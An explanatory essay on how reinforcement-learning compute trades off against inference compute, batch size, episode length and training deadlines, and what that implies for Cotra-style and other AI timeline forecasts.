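Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that the reinforcement learning curve is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

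This comparison depends little on the choice of performance scale. Like intrinsic performance, it measures how much compute of one kind replaces another at the same score, and stretching the scale doesn't change that ratio. The 10,000 is a round number, and the percentages taken literally give about 4,300. Ord checks them against a chart for o3, o1's successor, whose score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. That slope gives about 7,400.

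He then compares successive models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits his rule, by which ten times the training would replace about three times the inference. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but he infers its reinforcement-learning budget from the pattern, so this comparison doesn't independently confirm the rule.

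The next premise is that developers have nearly used up the increases in reinforcement learning compute that add little to total training compute. With pretraining compute fixed, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total by a larger proportion than the one before.

| Reinforcement learning, in units | Total training cost, in units | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
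| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer answers. These add to the cost of every use, while developers pay for training once. In a revised version the following month, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning before the cheap increases ended.

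Ord's most dramatic figure is less secure. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Citing Jones and a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Ord assumes that this is equivalent to about 1,000 times the inference compute, and therefore 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. But by Jones's ratio, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute is equivalent to 15 times the inference compute, so a hundredfold increase is equivalent to only 225 times. Under Ord's rule, that would correspond to about 50,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, which is still far beyond any developer's budget.

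Jones's agents also learned entirely by reinforcement learning. In Hex, ten times as much reinforcement learning replaced a fifteenfold increase in inference compute, whereas Ord estimates that it replaces a threefold increase for language models. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always give poor returns. The returns may depend on the algorithm, the task or how much the model already learned in pretraining.

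### Information per token

Ord gave a possible reason for the poor returns in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model predicts a token and then sees the correct one. With about 100,000 possible tokens, each token can provide at most about 16 bits of information. Late in training, when the model already predicts most text well, each token provides about 3 bits.

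A checker that reports only success or failure provides at most 1 bit of information per answer. For a 10,000-token answer, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less. The result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, the result is less surprising on average and carries about 0.47 bits.

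These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord says the argument may be much weaker than it first appears. Partial credit can provide more information. A bit about whether a solution works may also be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Predicting the slope of a performance curve from this calculation requires knowing how useful each bit is.

Ord suggests that the loss may appear as narrower learning. Pretraining covers nearly every subject people write about, while reinforcement learning improves the skills a developer chooses to train. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data, who sees "some amount of generalization" but also "fundamental limitations". This is the manager's impression and is not supported by measurements.

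### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it disputes how firmly Ord's estimates support his conclusion.

One objection is that there is little data. Ord read slopes from a few points on charts from a single company, OpenAI, which had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. Ord partly answered this in a revision with a labelled version that confirmed the hundredfold ranges, but all the training curves still came from OpenAI.

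The slope can also change with the algorithm. Epoch AI cites a study in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If the slope of reinforcement learning doubled and the slope of inference stayed the same, Ord's estimated factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and the two kinds of compute would be equally productive. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning when it was a small part of the training budget.

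The cost of a given capability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about 3, or about 5 per year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be less dependable elsewhere.

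Falling costs weaken Ord's claim that the burden of long answers will persist, but they do not refute his estimate of how much a given method gains from more compute. Better hardware and algorithms can make the same score cheaper to reach each year, even if doubling the compute in any one year adds little to the score.

### The record since October 2025

Capabilities have kept improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score in Epoch AI's table rose from 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is equivalent to 18 points a year, compared with an average of 14 for leading reasoning models since September 2024. This progress is consistent with the revised forecast, which allowed for another jump or two, but it is evidence against reading Ord's argument as a prediction of an immediate slowdown.

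His claim that gains must come from longer answers is easier to test, and some recent evidence goes against it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index with about a third of the output tokens and 40% of the cost per task. Both figures are imperfect measures of compute, because a larger network does more computation per token and prices include a company's margin.

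More inference also still helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 used experimental compute more efficiently in AI research tasks as it generated more tokens. The most intensive setup was 1.38 times as efficient as the model's ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more. With only six tasks, however, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that there is no stable general rate of return to inference. Extra compute helps most at intermediate skill, because a weak model mostly repeats its failures and a very strong one has already solved most problems. Since reinforcement learning changes a model's skill, it may also change the exchange rate that Ord tried to measure.

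#### Why overall progress does not show the return to reinforcement learning

Leading models without extended reasoning improved by 6 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 14 for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference, because reasoning models also use far more inference. The timing is also ambiguous, since in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* the acceleration begins in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

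Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has shared figures showing that its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, also improved over time. Developers may change the network, data, training tasks and algorithm between releases too. They rarely publish how much compute went into each training stage, so outsiders cannot plot capability against reinforcement-learning compute.

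DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 allow an unusually close comparison because they share a pretrained network. DeepSeek built R1 from that network mainly by reinforcement learning. R1 scores 139.7 on the index and V3 scores 133.1. Part of the 6.6-point gain comes from R1's much longer answers, and two models are too few to estimate how much ten times more training would add.

A developer could directly measure how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute by training copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of it, then testing each copy at several fixed limits on answer length. Khatri and colleagues published the training part of this experiment for a much smaller model. For the largest models, OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 are still the closest public equivalents.

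## What the results imply for forecasts of compute and time

Many forecasters of advanced AI estimate how much compute training a system would take, then estimate when a developer could afford it. If the noise-scale model is right, such a compute estimate is incomplete without a training time, because training the same system faster takes more compute.

### Compute under a deadline

Solving the trade-off curve for the number of samples gives

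E = E_min / (1 − S_min/S)

where S is now the number of updates that fit before the deadline. If every update takes equally long, S/S_min is the deadline divided by the duration of the shortest possible run. The table applies the formula to an invented task whose shortest possible run is 60 days.

| Deadline | Deadline relative to the shortest run | Total compute relative to the minimum | Machines relative to the 120-day run |
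|---|---|---|---|
| 600 days | 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 120 days | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 75 days | 1.25 | 5 | 4 |
| 66 days | 1.1 | 11 | 10 |

Finishing in 66 days instead of 75 more than doubles the total compute, and no number of machines can reduce the time below 60 days. The figures in the table are calculated for a fixed network size and the same compute for every sample.

A tight deadline may change a forecast date less than these multiples suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. If the compute developers can afford keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, needing five times the minimum compute postpones a system by about 13 months, and needing eleven times postpones it by about 19. But if the shortest possible run is longer than developers are willing to train, more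 money does not help, and they need a better algorithm, faster updates or a longer deadline.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the inefficiency of large batches twice. OpenAI's Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of optimizer compute with a large batch, so that figure already includes any extra compute the team used to finish sooner. Treating it as the minimum and then adding more compute for a two-month deadline would overstate the compute required.

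### Extrapolating from one measured speedup

In the Dota experiment, eight times the batch and compute gave a 2.5-fold speedup. A power law through that point has an exponent of log 2.5 / log 8, or 0.44, and predicts a 21-fold speedup from 1,000 times the compute. The noise-scale model predicts a quite different speedup, which depends on the critical batch size. Neither OpenAI team published such an extrapolation. The figures below are only arithmetic on their results, starting from the baseline batch of 122,880 time steps.

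| Assumption | 8 times the compute | 64 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with exponent 0.44 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 21 | None |
| Critical batch size of 270,000, fitted to the early speedup | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Critical batch size of 24 million, the average noise scale | 7.7 | 48 | 164 | 196 |

The first two rows fit the measurement equally well, but their predictions differ more than sixfold with 1,000 times as many machines. The third row doesn't fit the early measurement, but it may describe later training better, since the noise scale rose as the agent improved. With 1,000 times as many machines, reaching the same result would take 48 times as much total compute under the power law, 313 times as much under the second assumption and 6 times as much under the third.

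Under the noise-scale model, the exponent falls as the batch grows, from close to 1 for tiny batches to close to 0 for huge ones. For a small increase in batch size, it is 1/(1 + B/B_crit), where B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. The Dota figure of 0.44 is an average over one eightfold increase. If the critical batch size is 270,000, the next eightfold increase would speed up training only 1.2 times.

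The largest batch that Berner and colleagues tested was 16 times the baseline. At that size, the power law predicts a speedup of 3.4 and the fitted noise-scale curve predicts 2.8, a small difference given that the runs used untuned learning rates. At 64 times the baseline, the two predictions would differ by a factor of two.

### Whether harder tasks can absorb more parallel compute

McCandlish and colleagues observed in 2018 that the noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that for Atari, but training a Dota agent did not take vastly more updates. They suggested that much of the extra compute needed for more powerful models might run in parallel.

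By the definition of the critical batch size, E_min = S_min × B_crit, so a harder task that needs 1,000 times the samples takes no more sequential updates if its critical batch size is also 1,000 times larger. If it is only 100 times larger, the shortest run needs ten times as many updates.

Numbers from later sources partly support this idea. By day 42, Rerun had made about 1.7 million updates, each on nearly a million time steps. An Atari agent trained on 50 million time steps, as in Stooke and Abbeel's speed tests, makes about 20,000 updates with their largest A2C batch of 2,560 time steps. Rerun's batch was 384 times as large and it had made about 90 times as many updates, so it had used about 34,000 times as much experience. It had made only about three times as many updates as an Atari agent with a batch of 80.

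These ratios describe the batches that the teams chose, which may not have been efficient. Nobody measured the critical batch size of five-on-five Dota directly, and two kinds of game are too few to establish how that size grows with difficulty. The noise scale also excludes the time needed to generate a sample. A Dota agent can learn from a minute of play, but an agent doing a day's work may get no reward until the end of the day.

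### Long episodes

If each update has to wait for an eight-hour episode played with the latest policy, a 60-day run has time for 180 updates. With one-hour episodes it has time for 1,440, and with week-long episodes, eight. Extra machines can run more episodes side by side, which makes each update more accurate, but they do not shorten an episode, because its steps must happen one after another.

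Whether 180 updates are enough depends on the starting point and the target. The Tencent team's language model, which could already solve many of the problems, reached its AIME target in 15 updates with a batch of 8,192 answers, which would take five days at eight hours an update. *BroRL* started from a model that had already had 3,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, which would take 1,000 days at eight hours a round. A larger batch could reduce the number of rounds, but the published results do not show by how much.

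The deadline formula applies here too. Finishing a task in 180 updates takes twice the minimum compute if the task needs at least 90 updates, and six times the minimum if it needs at least 150. A task that needs at least 200 updates cannot be finished in 180, however much compute is used.

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes a related problem. If a video game takes ten hours, practising a billion games takes ten billion hours of machine time. A billion machines could finish all the games in ten hours, but every game would start with the same policy, and an update that waited for the results would come only at the end of those ten hours. A developer would need enough machine time for all the games and enough time in the schedule for successive rounds of learning.

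An episode can be shorter or longer than the time a person would spend working on the same task. An agent may write in an hour what takes a person a day, but a task that takes a person five minutes to set up can involve hours of waiting for a program or a physical experiment to finish.

#### Ways around the wait

OpenAI Five's rollout machines could send data from unfinished games because the heroes received frequent rewards and a critic could estimate the value of the rest of the game. Berner and colleagues calculated advantages by giving each later time step about 5% less weight than the one before, so most of the weight fell on roughly the next 20 steps. Splitting the data into 256-step pieces therefore lost little information.

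The same method is harder to use for a task with one reward at the end. GRPO has no critic, so it cannot assign an advantage to an unfinished answer. Adding a critic would allow earlier updates, but the critic's errors would bias those updates.

A developer could also make several updates from each round of completed episodes. Piché and colleagues made up to 16 updates per round without a noticeable loss. If that also worked for eight-hour episodes, 60 days would allow 2,880 updates instead of 180. But their experiment used much shorter answers, and the last updates in each round learn from episodes generated by an outdated policy.

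A third method is to generate episodes and update the policy continuously, as PipelineRL does, at the price of staleness.

| Time between updates | Updates in 60 days | Maximum staleness with eight-hour episodes, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 180 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 1,440 | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 8,640 | 48 |

Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL used data up to eight updates old, so the middle row may be feasible. The gain could still be smaller than it looks. If Song and colleagues' rule for the largest stable learning rate holds here, and the usual learning rate is already at that limit, eight times as many updates would require steps one eighth as long, and the policy could move no further in 60 days than before. If the usual learning rate is well below the limit, the extra updates would help.

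Continuous training can also favour quick solutions, because short episodes finish first and contribute to updates sooner. Waiting for the long episodes to finish removes this advantage but brings back the delay.

### Cotra's horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a horizon the largest uncertainty in a well-known forecast. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she illustrates with a system that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra worked with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and her report estimated how much compute would train such a system by comparing it with biological quantities such as the computation in a human brain. Her main formula for a neural network is

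training compute = F × H × K P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that set how the need for data grows with P. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience the model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to its parameters improves performance.

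Cotra considered values of H from one subjective second to several years plausible in 2020.

| Category | Range of H | Median training compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ |

The medians span a factor of ten million. Training compute growing 4.5-fold a year would take almost 11 years to cover that range, so this uncertainty affects her forecast far more than a fivefold penalty for a tight deadline.

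In one example, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a network to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed an effective horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and at least 3 billion parameters. Her result, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, corresponds to about 65 billion hours of experience. (The printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but the result fits 3 billion.) A developer could divide that experience into a million updates of 65,000 hours each, or a thousand of 65 million hours each. The formula gives the same compute for both, but the second run could be far quicker, or might fail because a thousand updates are too few.

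Effective horizon length (H) is more like the noise scale than a length of time, since it also describes how much data it takes to distinguish a useful change from noise. Many machines can gather that data at once if H is long because rewards are rare or unpredictable, but not if it is long because a single episode takes months. Two tasks with the same H and total compute may therefore have very different minimum training times.

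Cotra addressed the problem of elapsed time in footnotes but left it out of her formula. She expected that a long-horizon model would have to run thousands of steps per second, or training would take too long, and that people could supply only a tiny part of its training data. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year takes 8.8 hours, so a 60-day run could make 164 updates if every update waited for a year-long episode.

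#### Why the effective horizon may be shorter

Cotra gave several reasons why researchers might avoid long horizons. Human reviewers could reward promising early behaviour instead of waiting for its consequences. A model could learn short reasoning steps and combine them into long plans. Skills from short tasks might also work on longer ones. She cited OpenAI Five, which played well with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

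These methods could reduce both compute and waiting, while another of her suggestions mainly reduces compute. In some tasks, the agent acts only at the beginning, and the training program then runs the environment until the outcome is known. Running the environment may take little computation, but the update still has to wait for it to finish.

Most tasks also combine skills with different horizons. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. This average is the right quantity for estimating total compute. But a few very long episodes can determine training time, even when they hardly affect the average, if every update waits for them to finish.

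The formula makes compute proportional to the horizon length, H. In Hilton and colleagues' later digit experiment, which had no rare rewards to find, only part of the experience needed grew with the horizon. Training on some long horizons would therefore take less compute than Cotra assumed.

### Limits on batch size and run length

Epoch AI has modelled the limits of parallel training much more explicitly, but for pretraining. In its analysis of data movement, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so it makes 20N/B updates with a batch of B tokens. Within each update, GPUs have to exchange results about four times per network layer. If each exchange takes a minimum time, called the latency, then the largest model that fits in a training time t has

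N = t × B / (80 × layers × latency)

With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, each update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months of training allows about 2 billion updates. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in that time has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations to train. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall. Doubling the batch would double the largest possible number of parameters and, since compute grows with the square of that number, quadruple the compute of the largest training run, provided the larger batch did not require more tokens.

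Below the wall, machines start to spend more time moving data than computing. Epoch AI estimated that a three-month training run would become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Its main model assumes that the batch can grow with the cube root of N, based partly on the prediction by McCandlish and colleagues that the critical batch size rises as loss falls. Replacing this assumption with a newer estimate, in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, raised the threshold about 150-fold, to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

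Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* also treats latency as a limit on training speed, with diminishing returns from increasing the batch beyond its critical size. In reinforcement learning, the time it takes to generate an episode can limit speed much more. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a million-token episode takes 2.8 hours, over two million times as long as the 4.3-millisecond minimum for a pretraining update.

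Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expected leading models to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If total compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, compute per day has to grow by a factor of only 3.2 a year while runs keep lengthening at that rate, but by the full 4.5 once they stop. Larger networks and faster chips can absorb some of that increase, but any part that goes into larger batches is subject to the trade-off curve.

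Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains that long runs are worth avoiding because a competitor can start later with better hardware and algorithms. Its summary adds that a developer who rents machines has an incentive to wait, then run more of them in parallel close to the deadline.

Diminishing returns weaken the incentive to delay a training run until hardware and algorithms improve. Suppose the shortest possible run for some system takes three months, and the developer keeps whatever hardware and algorithms it starts with. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. If the developer started 2.25 months later and trained for 3.75 months instead of six, each dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much effective compute, but the run would need 2.5 times as much. In this example the least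 expensive run lasts about seven months, whereas with linear speedup a later start and shorter run would always save money.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The trade-off is much less visible in forecasts of when particular capabilities will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Cotra converted algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute and arrived at a median date of 2050. According to the same source, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE used her method for the compute requirement, then added the effect of AI automating research. A requirement calculated this way does not specify how long training takes. Modelling how automation speeds up research does not by itself show whether a single training run can use the extra compute in parallel.

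In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project instead extrapolated the length of tasks that AIs can complete with a given reliability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had measured this length by how long the tasks take people, and found that it doubled about every seven months, perhaps faster from 2024. AI Futures Project extended the trend to the task length it thought a superhuman programmer would need to handle, and most of its forecasts peaked around 2027. It allowed for faster growth as AIs learn general planning skills, for AI speeding up its own development, and for diminishing returns as compute growth slows.

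The post does not discuss batch size. But any difficulty developers had in training on longer tasks already affects the historical trend, so a forecast based on that trend implicitly includes those past limits. The extrapolation would overestimate the pace of progress if episode length began to hold back training more than before, and underestimate it if models learned to apply short-task skills to much longer tasks. The post cites Cotra's effective horizon as a precursor but notes that her definition differs. METR's figure measures how long a task takes a human, and it can grow even if training episodes get no longer.

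Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines why Cotra's forecast was too slow. One reason is that effective compute grew faster than either she or Davidson expected. The retrospective splits that growth into yearly multiples for factors including spending, the price of computation and the length of training runs. Doubling either the number of machines or the length of a run doubles total compute, but the two affect the number of updates differently. At a fixed network size, a longer run makes more updates, while more machines make each update larger or quicker.

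### Public figures on reinforcement-learning compute

Applying the deadline formula to a leading model requires knowing how much compute its reinforcement learning used. Public evidence in 2026 shows that this stage has grown, but includes few compute figures. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, an article in a trade newsletter, says that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of gains to further training and more reinforcement learning. This suggests that training after the base model became important, but doesn't show how much compute it used.

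Spending on training tasks is another indirect sign of the scale of reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year. That money would pay for the tasks an agent practises on, so the figure cannot be used to calculate processor time.

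A stronger claim comes second-hand from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog. It reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, said it used more compute to train its Composer 1.5 model after pretraining than was used to pretrain the base model. Even if this is accurate, a ratio for one model doesn't give the total compute or the number of updates, and it may not apply to larger developers.

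Estimates of compute are better for whole companies than for single training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. However, a company's total research compute is a poor substitute for the size of one training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes experiments, which a developer can run in parallel even when the updates within each experiment must happen in sequence.

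Converting processor time into operations adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a GPU's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining, because generating answers uses the hardware less efficiently. On the GPU model used in that calculation, exactly one million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning could therefore mean anywhere from 1.8 × 10²³ to 7.1 × 10²³ operations, an about fourfold range.

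Even an exact compute total is not enough to work out how short the training run could be. A developer would have to report how many updates and how much experience the model needed to reach the same score with at least two well-tuned batch sizes, along with the time per update.
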